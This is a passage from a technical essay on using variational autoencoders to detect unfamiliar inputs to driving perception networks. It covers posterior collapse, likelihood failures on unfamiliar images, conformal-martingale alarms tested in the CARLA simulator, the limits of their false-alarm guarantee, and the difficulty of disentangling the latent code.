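Sometimes the penalty in the ELBO dominates training. The encoder then outputs nearly the same standard bell curve for every image, so the code carries almost no information for the decoder to use. This failure, called posterior collapse, can affect all latent dimensions or only some. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes it as well documented and proposes a new remedy. The earlier remedies it lists include changing the weight of the penalty and giving the encoder more flexible distributions.

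*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that collapse can follow from the training objective itself, even without a poor search for weights. In this analysis, collapse sets in when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. The decoder's variance is the spread that the model allows around each reconstruction, and the eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Suppose the strongest pattern in a set of images is overall brightness, with a variance of 4. If the decoder allows a variance of 5, it can treat all differences in brightness as noise, and encoding them would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the reconstruction error. If the allowed variance were 1, encoding them would lower the total loss. A longer or better search would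 not prevent collapse in the first case, because the objective favours the collapsed solution.

The same reasoning suggests that a weak pattern could drop out of the code while stronger ones remain, which would matter if the weak pattern were a distant cyclist. Designers can also cause some of this loss deliberately. Ramakrishna and colleagues multiplied the penalty by a factor β above 1 to make individual latent dimensions easier to interpret, but at β = 1.9, with 30 dimensions, the code became uninformative.

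An engineer can check for collapse by computing the penalty in each dimension directly from μ and σ. A dimension whose penalty is close to zero across the whole data set is unused. Setting a pass mark is harder, because researchers disagree on how to define collapse. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) compares several definitions. The strictest requires the true posterior to equal the prior exactly. Under a more practical definition, from Lucas and colleagues, a VAE has collapsed if the KL divergence is below a small number ε for at least a share 1 − Δ of the data.

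Suppose night images make up a tenth of the data, and a VAE's codes carry no information about any of them. With Δ set at 5%, the VAE does not count as collapsed, because the definition requires the divergence to be small for 95% of the images and it is small for only 10%. The 2025 paper proposes a definition that applies to individual inputs, which would suit a safety argument better.

### Equal test scores and different networks

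The loss for a straight-line least-squares fit has a single minimum, but a neural network's loss is non-convex and has many. Where training ends depends on the random starting weights, the order of the images and, in a VAE, the random draws of ε. Programmers fix all these choices with one number, the seed. The training procedure does not show that the search has reached the lowest minimum, or that another seed would lead to an equivalent network.

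Manually chosen settings have similar effects. In Cremer and colleagues' experiments on clothing images, the Gaussian VAE reached an estimated log p(x) of −97.47 with a schedule that gradually introduced part of the objective, and −102.56 without it.

Networks with different weights often behave differently, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have treated the copies as interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the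 average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Pairs of copies also disagreed on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on some 300 million images were more accurate and disagreed less, but their disagreement still rose from 9% on ordinary photographs to 25% on the unusual ones.

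The medical case is closer to the certification problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease, repeating the last stage of training ten times from different random starting weights. The ten versions' scores varied more on an unseen type of camera than on the standard test set. Two versions were calibrated almost identically on each familiar camera but clearly differently on the new one. The new camera's sample had only 287 images, but the difference in spread was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

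Underspecification differs from the familiar problem of a network learning the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks predict cancer in the training data, so every network trained the same way on that data should learn to use them, and a reviewer who found the fault in one would have found it in all. With underspecification, a reviewer could examine a sound network and the manufacturer could ship an unsound one made by the same process from the same data.

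Test evidence therefore covers only the set of weights that was tested. When Aslam and colleagues retrained their perception network to recognise a pedestrian lying on the road, they produced a different network, and earlier tests with rain or glare would not automatically apply to it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour that matters, such as measuring accuracy separately for each skin type, or changing one feature of an input and checking that the output changes only as it should. Aviation's learning assurance also sets requirements for the training process.

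These experiments used classifiers and other predictors, not VAEs, but I see no reason for VAE monitors to be exempt. In one respect they are more exposed, because developers select a VAE by its ELBO or reconstruction error on familiar data, but it must respond correctly to unfamiliar data, where networks with equal scores behave differently.

### Likelihood on unfamiliar images

Even with perfect optimisation and perfect data, training a VAE would maximise the ELBO, which is not a measure of safety. The probability of failure on demand depends on the right answer for each input and on how often that input occurs in service, and the ELBO includes neither. Ordinary VAE training also includes no unfamiliar images, so it can lower their likelihood only indirectly. Total probability must add up to 1, so raising it for training images must lower it somewhere else, but nothing determines where.

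In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed modelling the density of the training data to detect unfamiliar inputs, and distrusting a network's output wherever that density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea on modern models, mainly Glow, a generative network that can compute log p(x) exactly and so has no ELBO gap. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

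Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more probable image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. With 3,072 values per image, the model gave an average house number a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than an average photograph of the kind it had trained on.

The same thing happened when they trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested on MNIST (handwritten digits), with 2.958 bits for clothing and 1.833 for digits. It also happened when they trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers, and when they trained on the large ImageNet collection and tested on three smaller ones. VAEs and PixelCNN, which models an image pixel by pixel, showed the same effect. Stopping the training of Glow early did not prevent it. However, a model trained on house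 numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. In a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result by the means and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model.

A VAE monitor can rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than the kind of data it was trained on. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood as the sign of an unfamiliar image. For images of a single uniform colour the AUC was 0.258, which means that the VAE gave the blank image a higher likelihood than a real photograph in about three pairs out of four. A camera with mud over its lens produces a nearly blank image, so a monitor of this kind could miss the fault. They also found that the VAE reconstructed house numbers surprisingly well, so an alarm based on reconstruction error could miss unfamiliar images too.

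### Attempts to repair the likelihood score

The first repairs appeared within a year or so. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that a very high likelihood should itself be suspicious. In a Gaussian with d dimensions and standard deviation σ, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from it. With 3,072 dimensions that is about 55 standard deviations. A point at the centre is the most probable single point and yet a sample almost never lands near it. They therefore compared a batch of M inputs with the typical value and accepted it if

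| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. They set ε by drawing many random batches from held-out familiar data.

With a VAE trained on clothing, the test flagged 37% of batches of two handwritten digits and 94% of batches of ten. It also wrongly flagged 3 to 4% of clothing batches. A driverless bus could gather ten frames in half a second, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the test assumes independent inputs. Larger batches don't always help. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave a set of printed letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every size. Nalisnick and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods.

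Their test treats an input as familiar unless there is strong evidence that it isn't. They write that a test for safety-critical uses should instead treat an input as unfamiliar unless there is strong evidence that it is familiar, and that such a test would need additional data sets.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed simplicity instead. They took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, which makes them progressively plainer, and the likelihood rose at each step. Their remedy subtracts the size of the losslessly compressed image, as in a PNG file, from the model's own figure:

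S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a high S indicates an unfamiliar input. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC on house numbers rose from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, the AUC reached only 0.736.

Serrà and colleagues tested Glow and a relative of PixelCNN. When Xiao and colleagues applied the correction to a VAE, they found a failure that the original tests had not shown. They proposed their own score, likelihood regret, which fixes the decoder and measures how much the ELBO improves when the program searches for the best code distribution for one image:

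LR(x) = ELBO\*(x) − ELBO(x)

This is essentially the amortisation gap for a single image. For images like those it was trained on, the encoder should produce a code close to the best one, but for unfamiliar images a separate search should find a much better code than the encoder does. The table lists the AUC of each score for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, with PNG as the compressor.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Likelihood regret |
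|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| One uniform colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 |

In the noise row, plain likelihood separated noise perfectly, and the correction reversed the result. Random 8-bit noise does not compress, so L(x) is about 8, while the VAE's own figure for noise is only 5.98. That gives S ≈ −2, lower than for most of the training photographs. A failing image sensor could produce such noise, so the reversal should concern anyone who hopes to add such a correction to an existing monitor.

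Likelihood regret shows no such collapse in the table, but it is weak on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble those of the training images. It also depends on keeping the decoder fixed. When Xiao and colleagues let the search also adjust the decoder, the AUC on house numbers fell to 0.195. The calculation took up to 0.3 seconds for a tiny image, and the camera in the simulated braking runs takes six pictures in that time.

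Other proposals also have weaknesses. Choi and colleagues used the variation between seeds by training several models and looking for inputs on which their likelihoods disagreed, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the reported performance. Ran and colleagues trained a VAE on images with added noise as a substitute for unfamiliar inputs and claim to have solved the problem. However, the designer still has to choose the strength of the noise in advance, and images can be unfamiliar in other ways. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also distorts the likelihoods of diffusion models, which are newer generators that work by removing noise in steps, and adapts the complexity correction to them.

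The VAE in the 2026 ECG study by Ibrahim and colleagues similarly scored almost perfectly on noise but little better than chance on unseen heart attacks.

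## How a variational autoencoder raises an alarm on unfamiliar inputs

An AUC measures how well a score performs across all possible thresholds, but a monitor in a moving vehicle needs a rule for when the score should trigger an alarm, preferably with a known rate of false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos used conformal anomaly detection, a statistical method that compares each new input's score with the scores of familiar inputs held out of training. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is rare for anything built on a neural network and would interest a certifier, but the guarantee covers only part of the finished monitor.

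### From reconstruction error to p-value

Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on the perception network's own training images, then collected 2,040 more images under the same random settings as a calibration set. The calibration images have to be new to the VAE. Networks tend to reconstruct their training images better than new ones, so a comparison with training images would make every new image look strange.

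The score of an image x with reconstruction x̂ is

s = ‖x − x̂‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. The program computes this once for every calibration image, before the car drives, and sorts the results. For each new frame it then computes a p-value, the share of the n calibration images whose score is at least as high:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ s) / n

If 204 of the 2,040 calibration images have a reconstruction error at least as large as the new frame's, the frame's p-value is 0.1. A frame that the VAE reconstructs worse than almost all calibration images gets a p-value near 0.

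The simplest alarm goes off whenever p falls below a chosen level, say 0.01. Its guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the examples carries no information. If the new frame and the calibration images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 2,041 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top 1% about 1% of the time. This holds however badly the VAE works and whatever the images show. (Strictly, the formula above gives 21 chances in 2,041, or 1.03%. The usual correction adds 1 to both the count and n, which gives 0.98% and also keeps p from ever being exactly zero.)

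At 20 frames per second, a false alarm on 1% of frames means one every five seconds on average, which is still far too many for this car. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore made the alarm depend on many p-values instead of one.

### Combining p-values into an alarm

On familiar inputs the p-values should scatter evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar inputs should produce many small ones. The monitor distinguishes the two cases with a martingale, which *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes as the capital of a bettor who gambles against the hypothesis that the data all come independently from one distribution. The power martingale starts with a capital of 1 and, for each p-value, multiplies it by

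a · p^(a−1)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and three such frames multiply it by 125. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and one of 0.64 would cut 125 back to about 78. If the p-values really are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair.

By Ville's inequality, if a fair bet starts with a capital of 1, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses α = 0.001, so the alarm is raised when the capital reaches 1,000. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, at most one such monitor in a thousand would ever raise a false alarm on familiar data, which would be very useful in a driverless bus.

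The best value of a depends on how small the p-values are, which nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid choosing one by averaging the capital over all values of a between 0 and 1. For three p-values of 0.01, this average is about 165.

The VAE's sampled code also lets them get several p-values from one frame. Their monitor repeats these steps for every frame:

1. The encoder turns the frame into a distribution over codes, and the program draws N codes from it.
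2. The decoder turns each code into a reconstruction.
3. The program scores each reconstruction against the frame and finds its p-value from the calibration scores.
4. It combines the N p-values into one martingale value, M.
5. It adds log M to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance δ, and resets the total to zero if the result is negative.
6. If the total exceeds a threshold τ, the alarm goes off.

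The running total is a standard procedure, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), and it keeps brief disturbances from setting off the alarm. In one familiar run, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly and the p-values dropped, but they recovered once the car had passed the sign. The running total also delays the alarm. One of the settings used N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If log M is 14 on each unfamiliar frame, each frame adds 8 to the total, and the alarm needs 20 frames, which take one second.

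### Two tests in a driving simulator

In the 200 braking runs, the monitor took an average of 19 frames, just under a second, to raise an alarm. That is impressive given how gradually the rain increased, by 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame on CARLA's 100-point scale. In 19 frames it could rise at most 9.5 points above the trained limit of 20, so the images were still only slightly unfamiliar when the alarm went off. The test did not include sudden heavy rain.

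The runs were short, though. If they all lasted about seven seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, the 108 familiar runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. A bus drives for hours every day, and 13 minutes without a false alarm is weak evidence that it won't have one daily. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames. They mention no separate runs for this search, so the results may overstate how well the chosen settings work.

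They ran the same test with deep SVDD, the distance-based method that beat the VAE on most of the unseen heart diseases. Deep SVDD can't produce several reconstructions of a frame, so its martingale combines the p-values of the last N frames. The alarm depends directly on the martingale, without a running total. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms or, where two settings tied, the one with the shorter delay. Neither method missed an unfamiliar run.

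| N | VAE: false alarms | VAE: average delay | VAE: time per frame | SVDD: false alarms | SVDD: average delay | SVDD: time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 of 108 | 19.8 frames | 19 ms | 1 of 108 | 20.9 frames | 2.2 ms |
| 10 | 0 of 108 | 18.7 frames | 37 ms | 0 of 108 | 17.8 frames | 2.2 ms |
| 20 | 0 of 108 | 18.5 frames | 75 ms | 0 of 108 | 13.3 frames | 2.2 ms |

On the following figures, deep SVDD is a better monitor than the VAE. With a window of 20 frames, it raised the alarm about five frames earlier than the VAE with ten codes, the best VAE setting that could process frames as fast as the camera supplied them. At 90 km/h, a vehicle travels almost 7 metres in that time. The VAE monitor also takes more than nine times as long per frame as the perception network it monitors, which needs about 4 milliseconds.

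For the test with painted lines, Cai and Koutsoukos trained the VAE on 506 images and calibrated it on 127, all recorded at noon in clear or cloudy weather while the car turned left, turned right or went straight. The perfect detection rate in that test is weak evidence. Every run had painted lines, and Cai and Koutsoukos give no count of false alarms on clean roads, so a monitor whose alarm was always on would have had the same result. The driving network had learned from 14 hours of human driving, while the VAE's 506 training images, at ten per second, cover less than a minute. Many scenes that were familiar to the driving network may therefore have been unfamiliar to its monitor.

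### The limits of the false-alarm guarantee

Ville's inequality requires p-values that are independent and evenly spread. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values of a frame's N reconstructions qualify because the reconstructions are exchangeable. The reconstructions are exchangeable with one another, but the argument also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. They aren't, because all N come from the same frame, and if that frame is hard to reconstruct, they all turn out badly.

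For a more extreme case than the speed-limit sign, suppose a familiar frame is among the hardest 1% and its ten reconstructions all have p-values of 0.01. With a = 0.5, the capital jumps from 1 to 5¹⁰, almost ten million, on that frame alone. Ten independent p-values this small would practically never occur together, but with ten reconstructions of one image, it could happen about once in a hundred familiar frames.

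The p-values would still be dependent even if each came from a different frame. *GridAnchor* (2026), which applies conformal tests to energy networks, notes that conformal p-values for outlier detection are positively dependent. They share one calibration set, so if that set happens to contain unusually easy images, all later p-values come out too small. With 2,040 calibration images, this second dependence should be minor compared with the first.

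The deep SVDD version has a different problem. It combines consecutive video frames, and Cai and Koutsoukos concede that p-values from such frames are not guaranteed to be independent or evenly spread. They reply that the camera must work much faster than the scene changes, so that neighbouring frames differ mainly by random noise and a short window of them is roughly exchangeable. This assumption looks doubtful in their own test, where a car at 90 km/h moves 1.25 metres between frames and the 20-frame window that worked best covers almost 24 metres. When the vehicle ahead gets larger in each frame, the order of the frames carries plenty of information. Even exchangeability within the window would not be enough, because twenty frames of one street within one second resemble each other far more than calibration images from many different runs do.

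The VAE version avoids putting consecutive frames into one martingale, but its running total then adds them up, with δ and τ chosen by trial and error. The complete alarm therefore has no proven false-alarm rate in either version. The theorem covers only the single-frame test, which would go off every five seconds.

Even for that test, the 1% is an average over all familiar driving. A monitor could meet it by raising no alarms on 99 trips and an alarm on every frame of the hundredth, perhaps because the rain on that trip was at the edge of the range covered in training. A developer can still count the complete monitor's false alarms on many hours of recorded driving, but a certifier should treat that count as ordinary test evidence and give it no extra weight because of the theorem.

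### Later versions

A monitor that looks only at the input can overlook a mismatch between the input and the network's answer. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to fix this by building the perception network into the VAE. The network first estimates the distance c to the vehicle ahead. A further small network turns c into a prior for the code, so the penalty in the training objective becomes

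KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))

and pulls each code towards a region that depends on the estimated distance, not towards one bell curve for all images. They also tried a weighted score, which multiplies each pixel's error by that pixel's contribution to the distance estimate. A badly reconstructed cloud then counts for less than a badly reconstructed car.

The system was retrained for emergency braking in CARLA and tested under three kinds of unfamiliar condition, with 50 runs each. The ranges cover two detector settings.

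| Unfamiliar condition | Misses, plain score | Misses, weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Rain setting of 30 to 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Vehicle ahead twice the normal size | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Distances of 15 to 45 m absent from training | 11–13 of 50 | 2–3 of 50 |

The rain test was easier than the 2020 test because it left out settings between 20 and 30. In the last row, the plain score missed about a quarter of the runs. A likely reason is that a car 30 metres away looks like something between a car at 14 metres and one at 46, so the decoder can reconstruct it fairly well even though the perception network never trained on that distance. The weighted score avoided most of these misses but raised false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 familiar runs, where the plain score raised none.

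Cai and colleagues had a worse result on a gearbox. A network that classifies gearbox faults from vibrations was right 99.1% of the time at the load it was trained on, but only 60.5% of the time at a higher load. The reconstruction score separated the two loads with an AUC of 0.58, barely better than chance (0.5). A score based on the distance between a recording's code and the average code of its predicted class reached 0.70.

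Drawing several codes per input, which only a probabilistic code allows, helped very little in these experiments. On the gearbox, the extra samples raised the AUC of the reconstruction score from 0.573 to 0.581. In recognising handwritten digits that were missing from the training data, they raised the 2020 method's AUC from 0.704 to 0.723, while the new version reached 0.878. Cai's (2022) dissertation, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, extends the series with two other kinds of generative network.

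In the driving experiments so far, the training and test images came from the same simulator. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, rebuilt the 2020 VAE and tested it on two other collections of driving video, the simulated Synthia and the real nuScenes. On Synthia its best AUC was 0.79, and its AUC for artificial rain drawn over the images was below 0.5. On nuScenes its AUC for the same kind of rain reached 0.87. They then trained on one collection and tested on the other, both with this VAE and with an alarm based on single latent dimensions. In six of eight such tests the AUC was around 0.5 or lower. They appear to have compared scores for single images, without the martingale. An alarm that accumulates evidence could do better, but not if the underlying score rates rain as more familiar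 than dry weather.

Their own design works on optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image between frames, so the appearance of buildings matters less. Two encoders compress the horizontal and vertical motion over seven frames, and the alarm uses the resulting codes instead of the reconstruction. On Synthia this gave AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and switching to the other collection lowered the AUC by at most 0.064. False alarms remained a problem when detecting hazardous motion, such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane. At a threshold that caught 95% of these cases, more than half of all alarms in the test were false. A prior fitted to the training data reduced that share to about 17%.

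Feng and colleagues also wanted the monitor to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, where the seven-frame version took about half a second per check. They cut the input to the motion between two frames, rounded the weights to 8 bits and added a Google accelerator chip. Each check then took 58.3 milliseconds, fast enough for 17 frames per second. But the shorter input made the monitor much less accurate. When both versions were trained on nuScenes and tested on Synthia's hazardous motion, 79% of the seven-frame version's alarms were correct, compared with only 37% of the two-frame version's, even before its weights were rounded. The version with near-perfect accuracy was therefore not the one that ran in real time. The 2020 VAE needed 492 milliseconds on the same hardware because most of its decoder could not run on the accelerator. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 7 metres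 in that time.

Some newer monitors replace the VAE with a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied image collection. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, measured how unusual an image's features are compared with those of the driving images in the training set. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. Their best model overall missed at most 2% of images with artificial raindrops on the lens, but about 35% of photographs taken in real rain. The best model for real rain still missed 22%. The gap between artificial and real rain is a reason to distrust the perfect rain results from CARLA. The threshold would also cause frequent false alarms, since 5% of familiar frames is one per second in the simulated car.

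*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the CUSUM alarm to another part of the vehicle, the networks that predict where other road users will go. When the designers knew the statistics of the changed conditions in advance, the average delay was 8.2 time steps and the AUC was 0.95. When they didn't, as with a real surprise, the delay grew to 12.4 steps and the AUC fell to 0.895, while the false-alarm rate stayed about the same.

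### Misses, harmless surprises and familiar mistakes

The conformal guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses. If a random number replaced the VAE's score, the p-values would be uniformly distributed for every input, familiar or not. The 1% limit on single-frame false alarms would still hold, but the monitor would miss 99% of unfamiliar frames. Its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore depends entirely on the score, and the evidence that the score works is experimental.

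Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves that for independent data, no conformal martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores unchanged. In a demonstration, the martingale stayed as low as before when handwritten digits were replaced by letters with closely matching scores. An ordinary stream of letters quickly triggered an alarm. A VAE can fail in the same way when it reconstructs unfamiliar images well, as it did with house numbers.

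Any score computed from the images can miss what Cai and colleagues call concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answers are different. They define four kinds of shift and report experiments on all but this one. A mechanic could cause concept shift by fitting a camera lens with a slightly wider angle. Every vehicle would then look smaller, and the network would overestimate its distance, but each image could still look like one from the training set.

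Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) introduces a CARLA data set that labels objects as harmful or harmless to the car and includes unfamiliar objects such as mailboxes, hay bales and newspaper boxes. Only about 6% of the familiar objects in its training data are labelled harmful. A mailbox on the pavement may be new to the perception network without affecting the drive, but a reconstruction score does not measure whether an object is in the car's way.

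Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether unfamiliarity predicts mistakes. They used a network that plans a car's path from camera images, and counted a failure when the plan was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or led to a collision that the human avoided. This happened in 1,606 of 5,119 recorded frames. They scored novelty with a density model of the planner's internal features, not with a VAE. The AUC for predicting failure was 0.500 (chance level) for features of the front camera image and 0.526 for features of the planner's top-down view of the scene. Novelty better predicted large errors in a second network, which draws lane maps, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

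Advani and colleagues got much better predictions for the planner by training a monitor on recorded failures. The monitor used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, and it reached an AUC of 0.900. Unlike a VAE, such a monitor needs labelled examples of failure, and its accuracy on those examples may not carry over to new kinds of failure.

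## Why the learned code is hard to read

The monitors tested in CARLA reduce everything unusual about an image to one number, so nobody can tell from an alarm whether rain, glare or an unfamiliar road caused it. The latent code seems a better place to look for the cause, since it describes the whole image in a fairly short list of numbers, and several research groups have tried to make it readable. A readable code would solve only part of the problem, because a VAE is opaque in three ways.

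### Three kinds of opacity

Reviewers can't trace a VAE's weights to requirements the way they trace lines of hand-written code. Nearly every weight is used to process every image, so no separate group of weights implements, for example, a requirement about heavy rain, and reviewers can't pick out weights that serve no requirement. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that this also hampers classical testing measures such as code coverage.

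A reviewer could ignore the weights and look only at the latent code, but its dimensions need not match individual real-world properties. A model can still achieve a high ELBO when one dimension rises with rain, falls with brightness and also varies with the number of parked cars, as long as the decoder can separate these factors.

Engineers also struggle to trace a failure to its cause. When a hand-written braking routine fails, they can replay the inputs, step through the program and find the faulty line. If they do the same with a network, they see only millions of multiplications. If the network got a distance wrong on a wet road at dusk, the cause could be the rain, the low light or the reflections. Knowing the cause would be useful while the vehicle is still moving. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that if rain is the problem, the car could switch from its camera-based controller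 to one that uses radar or a laser scanner.

### Disentanglement and the rotation argument

The usual proposal for making the code readable is disentanglement, which means that a change in one real-world factor changes only one latent dimension. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe a two-step process that first samples a few independent factors, such as rain and brightness, and then generates an image from them. They add that disentanglement has no widely accepted formal definition.

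The simplest method is the β-VAE, which multiplies the penalty in the ELBO by a number β greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

A larger β penalizes the VAE more for storing information in the code. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the intuition that the true factors are the most efficient description of the images, so a VAE that can store only a little information should end up using them.

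However, the images alone can't determine which factors are the true ones. Suppose a VAE has a perfect two-dimensional code in which z₁ is rain and z₂ is brightness. The prior is the standard Gaussian, whose density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2) and so depends only on the distance from the centre. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new code has exactly the same standard Gaussian distribution. Then add a step at the front of the decoder that undoes the rotation:

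z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

The rotated model generates the same images with the same probabilities as the original, so no one could tell from any number of images which model produced them. But each dimension of the rotated model mixes rain and brightness. If the rain alone increases by 1, u₁ rises by about 0.71 and u₂ falls by about 0.71. If the brightness alone increases by 1, both rise by about 0.71.

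Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any prior with two or more independent dimensions, Gaussian or not, infinitely many transformations mix every dimension with every other and leave the distribution of the code unchanged. The resulting models can't be distinguished from images alone, so a code learned only from images must be entangled with respect to at least some of those models.

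Disentanglement may still be possible. The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. The developer has to supply either labels or built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data. An ordinary VAE already has one built-in assumption, because its encoder outputs a separate, uncorrelated bell curve for each dimension. If the encoder stores rain precisely and brightness only roughly, the rotated model would need a tilted bell curve, which this encoder can't produce, so the two models have different ELBOs. Some axes are therefore preferable to others, but they may not be rain and brightness, and a developer needs labelled images to find out.

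### Twelve thousand trained models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how often existing methods succeed in practice. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. The images showed simple shapes, toys and cars with known factors, so they could score each code with six measures of disentanglement.

The method accounted for 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and a bad seed.

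Without labels, a developer can't tell which training runs happened to produce a disentangled code. Reconstruction error, the size of the penalty and the ELBO showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings that worked best on one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model on a different data set in only 59.3% of trials, not much better than chance.

The code that developers read also differs from the one used in training. Most methods penalise correlation between the dimensions of the sampled code, and that correlation fell as the penalty grew. But software usually takes the encoder's means, and for most methods the correlation between those generally increased. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a code can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another. A manufacturer who reports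 a good score would therefore also have to justify the choice of measure.

### A detector that names the cause

Ramakrishna and colleagues accepted that full disentanglement is extremely hard on real data, so they aimed for partial disentanglement. They wanted a few informative dimensions to separate from the rest, with one responding mainly to rain and another mainly to brightness. They also supplied labels, which CARLA provides automatically.

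The data consisted of eight scenes of 750 images each, with 4,000 images used for training and 2,000 for calibration. Two partitions were formed from these scenes, each a group in which one factor varies much more than the others. The rain partition contained three scenes with precipitation settings of 5, 40 and 50, and the brightness partition contained three scenes with brightness settings of 9, 25 and 40.

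Next they had to choose β and the number of latent dimensions. Their criterion was the mutual information gap (MIG). The mutual information I(z; f) between a dimension z and a factor f is the amount by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about f. The entropy H(f) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the code. For each factor, the gap compares the most informative dimension, z_a, with the runner-up, z_b:

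MIG = average over factors of [I(z_a; f) − I(z_b; f)] / H(f)

The gap reaches its maximum of 1 only when one dimension completely determines the factor and no other dimension carries any information about it. The gap is 0 when the two most informative dimensions are equally informative, or when no dimension is informative.

Trying every combination is slow because each trial means training a new VAE. Ramakrishna and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the most promising combination to try next. In about 14 hours, it selected β = 1.4 and 30 dimensions. An exhaustive search over 360 combinations took more than a week and selected the same values. That agreement is reassuring, but each trial trained only one network, and the random seed had a large effect in Locatello and colleagues' experiments.

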